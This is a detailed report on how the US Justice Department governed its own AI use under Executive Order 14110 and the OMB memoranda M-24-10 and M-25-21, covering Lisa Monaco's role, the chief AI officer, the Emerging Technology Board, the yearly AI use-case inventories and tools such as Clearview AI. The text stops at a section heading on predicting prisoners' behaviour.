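# Lisa Monaco and the Justice Department's oversight of its own AI under Executive Order 14110

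## The rules the department had to follow and Monaco's part in applying them

From 2021 to January 2025, Lisa Monaco was Deputy Attorney General of the United States, the Justice Department's second-ranking official, who runs the department day to day. In her last fifteen months in office, the department built a system for governing its own use of artificial intelligence under Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The system consisted of a board, a chief AI officer, a public list of AI tools, safeguards for the riskier ones, and a report on AI in criminal justice. Even with the order revoked, there is still the question of how a department that polices others governs its own AI, and who checks that it does.

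In a February 2024 speech at the University of Oxford, *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks*, Monaco said the department had used AI to classify opioids and other drugs and trace their source, and to sort the more than one million tips that the public sends the FBI every year. She described her role as that of chief operating officer, in a department with more than 115,000 employees and four major law enforcement components. Components, which are bureaus, divisions or offices such as the FBI and the Civil Rights Division, answer to the Deputy Attorney General, so a rule from that office applies to both FBI agents and civil rights lawyers.

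### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden's order placed more than 100 requirements on federal agencies, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Three of those requirements shaped how the Justice Department handled its own AI.

Two of the order's provisions reached the department indirectly, through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and manage. In section 10.1(b), Biden gave OMB 150 days to write guidance on agencies' use of AI (Federal Register, 2023). The guidance had to require every agency to name a chief AI officer, who would coordinate its AI use and manage the risks, and had to set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. In section 10.1(e), Biden told OMB to issue yearly instructions for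 an inventory of each agency's AI use cases. Agencies count their AI by use case, meaning one AI system or tool used for one purpose.

Section 7.1(b) required the Attorney General to give the president a report on AI in the criminal justice system within 365 days. The report had to cover sentencing, bail, parole, police surveillance, crime forecasting, prison management and forensic analysis, and recommend safeguards and limits on use. The department completed it in December 2024.

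### The safeguards in M-24-10

On 28 March 2024, the last of the 150 days OMB had been given, its director, Shalanda Young, issued M-24-10, which turned section 10.1(b) into binding rules. The safeguards in the memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), applied only to two categories of AI. AI is rights-impacting if its output "serves as a principal basis for a decision or action" about a specific person or organisation, with a legal or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential services. It is safety-impacting if its output produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

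A great deal hangs on "principal basis". A face-matching tool that gives a detective a name may or may not be the principal basis for what the detective does next, and an agency that wanted to avoid the safeguards could argue that a human always decides. Young left less room for that argument by listing uses that count as rights-impacting by default, whenever AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. That is a lower bar. The law enforcement entries cover:

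- assessing the risk that individuals pose, and predicting offenders, reoffending or victims;
- identifying suspects, forecasting crime and detecting gunshots;
- matching faces, fingerprints, irises or gait, and sketching faces or reconstructing them from genetic information;
- tracking people's location, or their cars through licence plate readers;
- monitoring social media and prisons;
- analysing criminal evidence, including genetic evidence, and breaking into computers during an investigation;
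- making determinations on sentencing, parole, probation, bail and pretrial detention.

A chief AI officer could rule that a tool on the list did not meet the definition, but only after a documented risk assessment of that tool in its context. The officer could not delegate the decision and had to report it to OMB within 30 days.

Before using a tool in either category, an agency had to write an impact assessment setting out the tool's purpose, its expected measurable benefit, whom it would affect most, how it might fail, and the source and quality of its data. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency could not use the tool. The agency also had to test the tool in conditions as close as possible to real use. If a vendor refused to share code or data, the agency still had to test the tool, either by querying it and studying its outputs or by sending the vendor test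 data and collecting the results. Finally, a reviewer who had played no direct part in developing the tool had to check the assessment and the test results.

The agency had further duties for as long as it used the tool. It had to monitor the tool for declining performance and for changes in its effect on rights and safety, and at least once a year carry out a human review that included a new real-world test. It had to reduce any new risk it found, and stop using the tool if it could not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It had to ensure that operators were trained, partly to counter automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and overlook contrary evidence. The agency also had to decide which actions the AI could not take without extra human oversight, and describe the tool in plain language in its public inventory.

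Rights-impacting tools carried six more duties. Agencies had to:

- test whether the tool performed markedly worse for some demographic groups, and correct disparities that produced unlawful discrimination or harmful bias;
- consult affected communities and the public;
- keep watching for discrimination after deployment;
- notify people when the AI led to an adverse decision about them;
- offer those people human review and a possible remedy;
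- let people opt out in favour of a human.

Several of these requirements were looser for criminal investigators. They could consult a representative group instead of the person under investigation, and they could delay notice, for instance until some point before a defendant's trial. They did not have to offer an opt-out where a tool served only to investigate crime. These exceptions are hard to object to, since an investigator cannot ask a suspect's permission, but they meant that protection against the department's most sensitive tools depended mainly on its own tests and reviews.

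Agencies had to meet these requirements by 1 December 2024 or stop using any covered tool that did not comply, unless they had an extension or a waiver. OMB could grant a single extension of up to one year for a use that could not feasibly comply in time. The agency had to apply before 15 October 2024 and explain how it would limit the risk in the meantime. An agency's own chief AI officer could waive one or more of the practices for a tool, with no fixed end date, after finding in writing that compliance would raise the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies had to recertify waivers every year and publish a summary of each, as far as law and policy allowed.

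Young also stated that the memorandum created no rights for the public, so a defendant could not bring a legal claim based on it. The department and OMB were responsible for enforcing it.

Much of the scheme did not apply to national security work. M-24-10 did not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, for which the U.S. Government's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* set separate rules. The inventory and the minimum practices also did not apply to the intelligence community, which includes parts of the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration. Two similar FBI tools could therefore be subject to different rules, depending on which part of the bureau ran them and on what system. If the rules covered a use that was too sensitive to list, the agency still had to include it in published totals.

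### Monaco's part

Monaco had told an audience at Oxford the month before Young issued the memorandum that the department "cannot be exempt from AI governance". For example, she said, if the department wanted a new AI system to help identify a suspect or support a sentencing decision, it would first have to "rigorously stress test" the tool and assess its fairness, accuracy and safety.

This was more a preview than a policy of her own. OMB had published a draft of M-24-10 in November 2023, Monaco said that the department was working on the guidance with other agencies, and both of her examples appear on Young's list. The final rule was broader than her hypothetical, because it covered tools already in use as well as new ones. It was also more forgiving, because her "must first" left no space for waivers. (In the same speech Monaco announced that prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences for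 crimes that AI made more dangerous, but that policy concerned defendants' AI and not the department's.)

M-24-10 then gave her post a formal role. Young required each large agency to have an AI governance board chaired by the deputy secretary "or equivalent", with the chief AI officer as vice-chair, and told agencies not to assign either role to anyone else. At the Justice Department, the equivalent is the Deputy Attorney General. The department was already forming its Emerging Technology Board and had named Jonathan Mayer as its first chief AI officer. Only the chief AI officer, however, could waive a safeguard for an individual tool.

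Monaco's office later listed its achievements in the Department of Justice's *Shaping the Department's Artificial Intelligence Efforts*. They included "a comprehensive AI governance program" with an inventory, risk mitigation, and testing and monitoring of the uses most likely to affect rights and safety. The list is good evidence of what the office set out to build, but it contains no figures, so it does little to show how many tools had passed a test.

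### The change of rules in 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of taking office, but M-24-10 remained in force. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he called for OMB to revise the memorandum. The new OMB director, Russell Vought, replaced it with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. By then, the minimum practices of M-24-10 had bound agencies for four months, and Monaco had been in office for only the first few weeks of that time.

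Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, told agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" but kept most of the existing requirements. Agencies still need a chief AI officer, a board chaired at deputy secretary level, a published compliance plan and a yearly inventory. A single category, high-impact AI, replaces the previous two and uses the same "principal basis" test. Seven minimum practices remain: testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, monitoring, operator training, human oversight, a route of appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. An agency must still stop using a high-impact tool that does not comply.

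| | Young's M-24-10 | Vought's M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| When a listed use triggers the safeguards | AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | AI is a principal basis for the decision or action |
| Who can rule that a listed use does not qualify | The chief AI officer alone | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| Comparing performance across demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | No separate duty; the impact assessment covers planned steps against unlawful discrimination |
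| Telling people about an adverse decision | Required, with delay possible in investigations | Not among the minimum practices |
| Opting out in favour of a human | Required where practicable, except in criminal investigations | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Pilots | Encouraged as a last stage of testing, with safeguards | Exempt from the practices if limited in scale and time and certified by the chief AI officer |
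| Extensions | Up to one year, from OMB | No provision |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

The first row probably matters most. Under M-24-10, an agency had to presume that a listed tool was rights-impacting if it significantly influenced an outcome, and then had to make the case that it wasn't. Under M-25-21, the question of "principal basis" has to be settled before the presumption applies.

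The list is also shorter. Vought kept suspect identification, crime forecasting, biometric matching, social media monitoring and sentencing, but dropped prison monitoring, forensic genetics, the prediction of victims and the detection of deception. The Justice Department could plausibly use AI for the dropped purposes, since it runs the federal prisons and the FBI's crime laboratory. Such tools can still meet the general definition of high-impact AI, but the department now has to determine that itself because they are no longer presumed to be high-impact.

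M-25-21 gave every high-impact tool until April 2026 to comply, sixteen months after Young's original deadline. Under M-24-10, even a tool with the longest possible extension would have had to comply by 1 December 2025.

### What rested on statute and what rested on the order

The AI inventory was the hardest requirement to undo because Congress had put it into law. Trump first ordered agencies to compile one in Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 118-905* recounts, and Congress made it a statutory duty two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. Section 7225 of the Act, found in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Responsibility of Director* section, directs OMB to require agency heads to keep an inventory of current and planned AI uses. Agencies must also publish it, as far as the protection of law enforcement and other sensitive information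 allows. Section 10.1(e) of Biden's order built on that duty. The yearly inventories continued after the order was revoked. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) cites the Act, and Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counted 3,611 uses across 56 agencies in the resulting inventories.

However, Section 7225 requires only a list. It does not require an agency to test a tool or to stop using one that fails. As enacted, the duty also lasts only five years, until around the start of 2028.

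The minimum practices have a weaker legal basis. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI but largely leaves the choice of safeguards to OMB. Vought could therefore rewrite M-24-10, though he could not leave agencies without guidance. The chief AI officer and the governance board survived because the new administration wanted them too. Only Executive Order 14110 required the criminal justice report, and Biden's instruction to supplement the report with further recommendations lapsed when Trump revoked the order.

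Some members of Congress had tried to put the safeguards themselves into law. H.R. 7532, which the House Oversight Committee approved in March 2024, would have required protections proportionate to risk and a public charter for each high-risk system. The bill is not among the five AI laws GAO reviewed in 2025, and OMB policy still sets the safeguards on the Justice Department's AI.

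## The Emerging Technology Board and the chief AI officer

Monaco announced the Emerging Technology Board at an IBM security conference in New York in November 2023, within weeks of Biden's order. The department's Comprehensive Cyber Review, an internal study of how it dealt with cyber threats, had recommended such a board before the order. The board began with a modest role, advising the department's leaders on the ethical and lawful use of AI and sharing what worked, according to the Justice Department's *Readout of Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco's Trip to New York*.

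Jonathan Mayer joined the department at the end of January 2024, having committed to stay at least twelve months before returning to his professorship (Princeton University's *DOJ designates Mayer to serve as first chief science and technology adviser*). Attorney General Merrick Garland designated him chief science and technology advisor and chief AI officer on 22 February (the Justice Department's *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Designates Jonathan Mayer to Serve*). Monaco's office later listed the designation among its achievements in *Shaping the Department's Artificial Intelligence Efforts*, which may be why the appointment is sometimes credited to her. The board and the officer both predated M-24-10, so the department had to fit them to the memorandum's rules afterwards.

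Mayer taught computer science and public affairs, and had a doctorate in computer science and a law degree from Stanford. FedScoop's *DOJ picks Princeton computer scientist as its chief AI officer* lists earlier posts as chief technologist in the Federal Communications Commission's Enforcement Bureau and as an adviser to Kamala Harris in the Senate. At the Justice Department he reported to Monaco and led a new team of technologists in the Office of Legal Policy, which develops policy for the Attorney General and the Deputy Attorney General. The chief information officer, a separate official in another office, ran the department's computer systems.

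### Who sat on the board

M-24-10 made the Deputy Attorney General chair of the board and the chief AI officer vice-chair. The Justice Department's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (October 2024) describes a slightly different arrangement, in which the chief AI officer chaired the board, or the Deputy Attorney General did "when in attendance". This probably complied with the memorandum, since vice-chairs normally stand in for absent chairs, but it suggests that the department expected Mayer to run most of the meetings.

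Twenty components had seats on the board. They included those with the most sensitive uses for AI, such as the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the Marshals Service and the Bureau of Prisons, and those with the most reason to object, such as the Civil Rights Division and the Office of Privacy and Civil Liberties. The Office of the Pardon Attorney also had a seat. Five more offices, including Garland's and Monaco's, took part regularly. Members voted, kept their components informed and chose people for working groups, each of which dealt with one aspect of emerging technology. The board had no members from outside the department, which instead promised recurring events with outside groups, building on Monaco's Justice AI roundtables.

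By October 2024 the board's role had expanded from advising to also developing policy and carrying out governance. The board still did not rule on individual tools, which was Mayer's job.

Some components had their own review bodies. The FBI had set up an AI Ethics Council in November 2021, two years before Monaco announced her board. *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the department's Office of the Inspector General, describes how the council worked. Once a project moved from research into planning, its team had to submit a form covering its purpose, benefits, risks, privacy and plans for monitoring. The council then met the team and decided by majority vote whether the project met ethical requirements. A team that failed had to revise its plan or retire the project. The DEA had its own Emerging Technology Board, which had the same name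 as the department's. Neither body could replace department-wide review, so a new FBI tool had two sets of reviewers.

### One tool's path through the plan

Suppose that in late 2024 the Bureau of Prisons had wanted to buy software that transcribes prisoners' phone calls and flags some of them for staff to hear. The bureau would first have reported the tool to the department and said whether it thought the tool affected rights or safety. If the bureau had failed to report it, the department might still have found it through other checks. The department was adding AI questions to the cybersecurity and privacy reviews that new technology already had to pass, and the board planned to search purchasing and IT records for AI that components had not reported.

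The board would then have reviewed the submission and discussed it with the bureau. It gave priority to tools that raised new questions about M-24-10's definitions. The bureau's tool would have raised few, because prison monitoring was on Young's list.

Next, Mayer would have decided whether the use belonged in the category. Under the department's fairly strict default, a listed use stayed in the category unless "unusual facts" made it significantly less risky than a typical tool of its kind. Software that only transcribed calls might have qualified for that exception, but software that selected prisoners for closer scrutiny almost certainly would not have.

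The bureau would then have had to complete an AI impact assessment. The department modelled this process on its long-standing privacy reviews and asked the Office of Privacy and Civil Liberties to coordinate it with Mayer and the board. This was sensible because components already knew the privacy process and could not easily bypass it. If the software used generative AI, for instance to summarise calls, the assessment would have added requirements specific to that use.

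A privacy review is better at establishing what data a system collects and who can see it than at finding out whether the system works. The department was starting a separate programme to test performance quantitatively in real-world settings. With the prison software, testers might have counted how many important calls it missed and checked whether it made more errors with some accents than others.

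Finally, Mayer would have let the bureau use the tool if he decided it complied. If it did not, he could have granted a waiver after the board advised him. The department had no waiver criteria beyond those in M-24-10 and aimed to make "minimal use" of waivers. Without a waiver, Mayer would have directed the bureau to suspend the launch or, if staff were already using the tool, to stop using it.

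### The targets for 2024 and 2025

The department did not expect to get every existing tool through this procedure by M-24-10's deadline of 1 December 2024. Its targets were:

| | By the end of 2024 | By the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Prioritised rights- or safety-impacting uses | All such uses |
| Quantitative testing | A pilot on selected uses | All such uses |

The Justice Department said in the plan that it expected to use extensions to meet these dates. The longest extension OMB could grant ended on 1 December 2025, so even the later target left almost no spare time. The department missed that target, and when it published its 2025 inventory, none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment, MeriTalk reported, and other components were in a similar position.

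The department deserves credit for giving notice of the delay. But its schedule put the decisive reviews of most of the riskier tools already in use after the January 2025 change of administration, when neither Monaco nor Mayer was likely to be there to insist on them.

### Where the design was weak

On paper, Mayer could order any component, including the FBI, to stop using a tool that broke the rules. However, the department made his and the board's rulings subject to its "overall Department governance structure". It cited a statute that places the department's functions under the Attorney General and a regulation that lets the deputy exercise the Attorney General's powers. An FBI director who disliked a ruling could therefore take it to Garland or Monaco.

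A department with one accountable head could hardly have arranged this differently, and a ruling backed by Monaco would carry more weight at the FBI than one from an adviser on a twelve-month commitment. The more serious problem is that the plan had no provision for recording or publishing a reversal, so if Garland or Monaco had overruled Mayer, the public might never have found out.

A second weakness was that most of the department's AI systems were commercial products whose code, models and data Mayer and the board generally could not examine. M-24-10 accepted outside testing in such cases, but that testing is much better at measuring how often a tool fails than at explaining why. The board had only planned to "consider" how to obtain more access through purchasing.

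A component might not know that it had AI to report. FBI staff told the DOJ OIG that vendors may build AI into a product without disclosing it. The FBI could be certain only if it received a software bill of materials, a list of what a piece of software contains, and vendors seldom supplied one. Staff could therefore be using AI that had never been reviewed, because every later step in the department's procedure depends on someone first reporting the tool. The FBI had partly addressed the problem for some facial recognition products by testing their accuracy with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement laboratory.

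Testing would have been hard even with full access. According to MeriTalk, the Inspector General had already warned the department of "a lack of robust and verifiable measurement methods for risk and trustworthiness" in AI. Without such methods, the target of testing every high-risk use within about fifteen months looks ambitious.

The department acknowledged in its plan that money and "current hiring authorities" limited its AI workforce. Mayer told the auditors that recruiting and keeping technical staff was the department's biggest challenge in adopting AI, and that its pay was far below the private sector's. But the department was at least partly responsible for the shortage, because Mayer also said it had not used the special hiring powers that the law already gave it. Other agencies had used such powers to create a separate pay scale for cyber jobs.

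### An outside appointment

Mayer was an unusual choice. In *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, a 2025 Stanford study, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues looked for chief AI officers at 266 federal agencies and found 80 whose names were public in October 2024. Of those, 71 already had another senior job, most often as chief information officer. Only the Justice Department had hired from outside government. Three of the 80 had doctorates in computer science.

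Officials whom Wang and colleagues interviewed defended the usual practice of giving the role to someone who already had another job at the agency. They said that an insider knows the agency's systems and people, which helped agencies meet tight deadlines, and that a small agency may not have enough AI work to fill a full-time post. Officials at larger agencies saw more value in a dedicated officer, because the volume of AI work and of questions from Congress and the press could overwhelm someone with another job. One interviewee thought that even the council of chief AI officers had too little knowledge of AI.

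On these arguments, the Justice Department chose well. It is a large agency with difficult uses of AI, and Mayer could follow both the code and the criminal procedure. He also had two titles, but he did not have to run the department's IT. The choice was weaker on continuity, because the post gave one person the power to rule on categories, grant waivers and stop tools, and Mayer had promised to stay only a year.

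These offices were short of money across the government. Wang and colleagues found that agencies requesting funds for their chief AI officers' operations asked for an average of $270,000, excluding the much larger Defense Department. That is not much more than the top salary the Justice Department later offered for Mayer's post.

### What the Inspector General found

On 19 December 2024, Inspector General Michael Horowitz released the audit of the FBI and the DEA, the closest outside look at AI inside the department during Monaco's tenure. Congress had ordered it in a 2022 defence law meant to speed up the intelligence agencies' adoption of AI. The auditors therefore examined the FBI, all of which belongs to the intelligence community, and one small DEA intelligence office with less than one per cent of that agency's staff. They did not assess Monaco's board or compliance with M-24-10, and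 they criticised the two agencies partly for using too little AI.

The FBI began drafting its AI policy in January 2023 but did not publish it until October 2024, too late for auditors from the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (OIG) to evaluate it fully. The FBI was still compiling its first complete inventory of its AI, and a survey of its AI needs that began in November 2023 was unfinished in September 2024. The OIG credited the FBI with initiative but warned that changing rules could leave a backlog of projects waiting for the Ethics Council's approval.

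The DEA office had one AI tool, supplied by another intelligence agency, for sorting and summarising foreign reporting on drugs. Its staff otherwise reviewed thousands of investigative reports a month by hand. The DEA's wider AI policy and its guidelines for reviewing and approving AI uses were both drafts, so the component-level body the department cited in its compliance plan had few finished rules to apply.

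Neither the FBI nor the DEA had sent Congress a report on its AI efforts that was due in June 2023. Fifteen of the law's provisions applied to them, and ten of those depended on action by the Director of National Intelligence. The FBI had met three of the other five, and the DEA office had met four. The DOJ OIG (2024) announced that both agencies had accepted all five of its recommendations.

This is mixed evidence about Monaco's system. The FBI had a council with a defined procedure, which is more than many agencies could show. But the department's board relied on components to report their AI, and in late 2024 the FBI, its largest law enforcement component, was still finding out what AI it had.

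### The board and the post after Monaco

Mayer left in early 2025, and the department has not publicly named a successor. GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, a list of agency AI leaders last updated on 19 October 2026, gives the Justice Department's as "Unknown". Someone has apparently been doing at least part of the job, since the chief data officer described working closely with the chief AI officer during 2025, without giving a name, in the Justice Department's *Fiscal Year 2025 Chief Data Officer Annual Report* (2026), published in April. The FBI has a publicly identified chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, according to the Potomac Officers Club, which runs events for government contractors.

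The department began recruiting for Mayer's old post on 21 May 2026 with a vacancy notice titled *Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer/Chief Science and Technology Advisor*, which offered up to $228,000 a year. The job is permanent, which would address the continuity problem, and it still includes managing AI risk across the department. Mayer reported to the Deputy Attorney General, but the new officer will report to the head of the Office of Legal Policy "or as otherwise delegated", the department told applicants. The extra layer between the post and the deputy's office would weaken an officer who has to tell the FBI to switch off an AI system. Applications closed on 10 June, and four months later GovCIO Media still listed no one in the post.

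There is no public sign that the Emerging Technology Board still meets. M-25-21 kept the requirement for a board, so it may continue in some form, perhaps under another name. But the April 2026 data report, the vacancy notice and the department's current AI page do not mention it. The department created a task force on AI misuse in November 2026, but it coordinates enforcement against others (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

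OMB required agencies to finish a new compliance plan by 30 September 2025 and release it publicly. Its instructions are reprinted in the plan of CSOSA (2025), the agency that supervises offenders in the District of Columbia. In April 2026 the Justice Department still listed its compliance plan as work to complete, along with an interim AI policy, an AI strategy, a governance rubric and a campaign to teach staff about AI. The department's last public strategy dates from December 2020. CDO Magazine's *OIG Flags US Justice Department's Outdated AI Strategy* (2024) reports that the Inspector General criticised the department for not updating it.

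On 21 November 2026, almost fourteen months after the deadline, the department's AI page still had no compliance plan, strategy or interim policy. The department may have finished some of them internally, but at least the compliance plan was supposed to be public. In September 2026, Trump signed an order telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which researchers normally reserve for systems far more capable than people. The department's page is now called *Super Intelligence* and uses the term for all of the department's AI. The only resource it lists is the yearly inventory, which is still called the AI Use Case Inventory.

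## The inventory of AI uses and the state of the safeguards

The yearly inventory was meant to help Mayer and the board, who could govern only the tools they knew about, and outsiders, who could judge the department's safeguards only from what it published. By January 2025 the department had a much more complete list of its AI than ever before, but it has since published little to show that the riskiest tools on the list passed the required checks.

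### How the department compiled the 2024 list

The board wrote a single template for all components. Department leaders sent component heads a memo explaining what to report, and staff answered questions in focus groups. The components' responses went into a database, where working groups, the board and Mayer reviewed them for gaps and inconsistencies. According to the Justice Department's compliance plan, components had to report every AI use except the kinds that the board and Mayer had exempted, and Mayer had to certify that each omission fit an exemption.

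All 42 components responded, according to the Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* page. That was an improvement on earlier years. But the department described the inventory's contents as information "as reported by the components" and did not mention the planned checks of purchasing, IT and privacy records, so the board may not have finished them before publication.

The number of entries also depends on how the department counted. If several components used the same commercial tool only for the same purpose, the department could list it once. A translation program used in ten offices might be a single entry. Biometric Update's *FBI's AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn't keeping up* points out that this can hide differences in how each component uses a tool.

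The department also combined the inventory entries for its e-litigation tools, the software lawyers use to search and sort case documents. It acknowledged that lawyers use these tools in settings that affect people's rights, but said the AI features varied so much that some uses might not qualify as rights-impacting. It had begun writing a department-wide policy for the tools. Combining the entries was convenient, but it removed detail where a defence lawyer would probably want it most, because software that ranks documents can affect whether a prosecutor notices evidence that helps the accused.

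For sensitive law enforcement details, the department applied the standard of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. It said it had leaned towards releasing part of an entry rather than withholding all of it.

### From 15 uses to 241

The department's 2022 AI inventory was one page long and listed one use, an FBI system for analysing crime tips. A federal advisory subcommittee complained about this in *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory by Limiting the Sensitive Law Enforcement Exception* (2024), noting that the FBI had by then used facial recognition in investigations for almost a decade.

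| Inventory | Entries | FBI entries | Entries in the riskier categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 1 | No such category |
| 2023 | 15 | 5 | No such category |
| 2024 | 241 | 19 | 124 |
| 2025 | 315 | 50 | 114 |

FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* gives a count of four AI uses for 2023, which matches an undated Department of Justice list covering drug analysis, crime tips, records management and legally privileged documents. The department's fuller 2023 file has 15. The department had evidently expanded its list by January 2024, when FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported an entry that was missing from an earlier version.

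The department advertised an increase of 1,507%, which matches growth from 15 entries to 241. OMB's consolidated data and the Department of Justice's *Chief Data Officer Annual Report* (2026) both have 240 entries, though the missing entry makes no practical difference. The report still gives the increase as 1,507%, although 240 entries would make it exactly 1,500%.

Most of the increase probably came from better counting. The 15 uses in the 2023 file came from seven components, which did not include the Marshals Service or the Bureau of Prisons. Across the government, reported uses roughly tripled, from the 710 given in FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* to 2,133 in January 2025. At that rate, the department's list would have gained about 30 entries, but it gained 226. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026)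 attributes even the government-wide growth partly to clearer reporting instructions, though it also found a real expansion in use.

### Where the safeguards stood when Monaco left

Agencies had to submit their 2024 inventories by 16 December. The next day, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) covered 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses at 37 agencies, not including the Justice Department. By 23 January 2025, OMB had data from 41 agencies and the number of such uses had risen to 351.

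The Justice Department's 124 uses account for the entire difference, since the other three late agencies (the Education Department, the Transportation Department and the National Credit Union Administration) reported none in those categories. Because the Justice Department reported late, OMB's December publication left out more than a third of the government's riskier AI uses.

The Justice Department put just over half of its entries in the riskier categories, compared with 12% for all other agencies combined. Even the Department of Homeland Security, which also does a great deal of policing, put only 34 of its 183 uses there. Some of this gap must come from the nature of the Justice Department's work, but it also fits Mayer's strict default for listed uses. The department does not seem to have mislabelled its tools on a large scale to avoid the safeguards.

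It is much less clear how many of the 124 uses met the minimum practices. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) required agencies to report extensions and waivers, but neither the department's inventory page nor OMB's summary table divides the 124 into those that complied, those with extensions and those with waivers. On 21 January 2025, the day after the change of administration, the department's page still described information on "risk mitigation strategies" as "forthcoming".

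The department most likely had extensions for most of these uses. It had counted on extensions in its compliance plan, and they were common elsewhere. Agencies had them for 206 of the 227 uses in OMB's December data, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1,700*. The department probably had few waivers, since it had aimed to avoid them.

An agency that received an extension may still have completed some of the safeguards. Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, reported in *AI in Action* (2025) that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of their riskier uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Many tools must therefore have had an assessment and still needed extra time for some other safeguard. But her figures were as of 16 December, before the Justice Department's uses were in the data, so they are not evidence that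 the department had made similar progress.

If most of the 124 did have extensions, the department could lawfully keep using those tools without the full set of safeguards. Monaco had said at Oxford that rigorous testing must come before use, but the extensions allowed testing to come afterwards for tools already in use.

### The Marshals' use of Clearview AI

The Marshals Service, whose work includes tracking down fugitives, uses facial recognition software from Clearview AI. An investigator submits a photograph of an unknown person, and the software searches for similar faces in a database of billions of images that the company scraped from the internet.

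The Marshals first listed Clearview in the 2024 inventory, but GAO found that they had been using it since May 2019 and did not require staff to be trained until February 2023.

According to FedScoop, the department wrote in its 2025 inventory that the tool "assists with the possible identification of an investigative subject". A match is only an "investigative lead" and is "never grounds for law enforcement actions". Investigators must corroborate it by other means before acting on it.

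These limits are sensible, but they govern what investigators do with a match and don't address how often matches are wrong. Corroboration can also be weaker than it sounds. If an investigator shows a witness the photograph the software picked out, the witness may identify the wrong person because the software found someone who looks like the suspect. Biometric Update notes that journalists and others have documented wrongful arrests after mistaken facial recognition matches.

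Young's list included identifying suspects by their faces, so the December 2024 deadline applied to Clearview. Contract records in Biometric Update's *Clearview Contracts* (2026) show that the Marshals added $20,000 to their Clearview order on 13 February 2025, so they apparently kept using the tool. The reported parts of the inventory entry do not show whether it complied or had an extension or waiver. An extension seems most likely, given the department's plans.

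If an agency follows the rule that a match is never grounds for action and treats every match as only a lead, it can also argue that the tool never meets the "principal basis" test in M-25-21, however much the lead shapes the investigation.

Agencies have used this argument for other tools. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the riskier category. Nine were Justice Department law enforcement uses, and the downgraded tools included machine learning that sorts threats for FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. The department has not applied this reasoning to all of its facial recognition, since the FBI still classes some as high-impact.

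### What changed in the 2025 inventory

The department published its 2025 inventory in January 2026. MeriTalk reported that 188 of the 315 entries were active uses, and law enforcement accounted for about 62% of deployed uses. According to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*, the department acknowledged that the list was incomplete, citing "recognized information sharing restrictions".

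New use probably accounts for more of this growth than it did in 2024, because the department had already surveyed every component a year earlier. The FBI went from 19 uses to 50, and the Civil Division, which represents the government in civil cases, went from one to 17. The Executive Office for United States Attorneys reported using a generative AI tool from the data company Palantir, deployed in June 2025, to combine and analyse case information.

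The total number of uses rose by 31%, but the number in the riskier category fell from 124 to 114, or from 52% to 36% of all entries. The share fell partly because M-25-21 defines the category more narrowly, which led to nine downgrades, and partly because many of the new entries were ordinary office tools.

The FBI's nine high-impact uses were all law enforcement tools already in use, and none had a completed impact assessment. MeriTalk reported that the bureau described its monitoring and fail-safes as still in progress. According to Biometric Update, eight of the nine appeared to use outside vendors' systems, and the FBI often gave a generic label instead of the vendor's name. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told FedScoop that outsiders "don't really have insight into the quality of AI" the bureau uses.

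Langevin (2026) explains in *Who Governs Government AI?* that a completed assessment under M-25-21 carries the signature of someone who accepts the risk. If the assessment is unfinished, no identifiable official has taken responsibility for the tool in the way the rules require.

The FBI still had until April 2026 to comply, however, and its situation was common. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses deployed across the government lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

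Blank entries can also be legitimate. The department left every risk management field empty for Amazon's Rekognition software, which the Marshals were considering using to find duplicate prisoner records by comparing faces. The Marshals had not deployed the software, so the safeguards were not yet due. Amazon has barred police from using Rekognition's face comparison in criminal investigations since 2020, and FedScoop could not determine whether the ban would cover this use.

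### Predicting what prisoners will do

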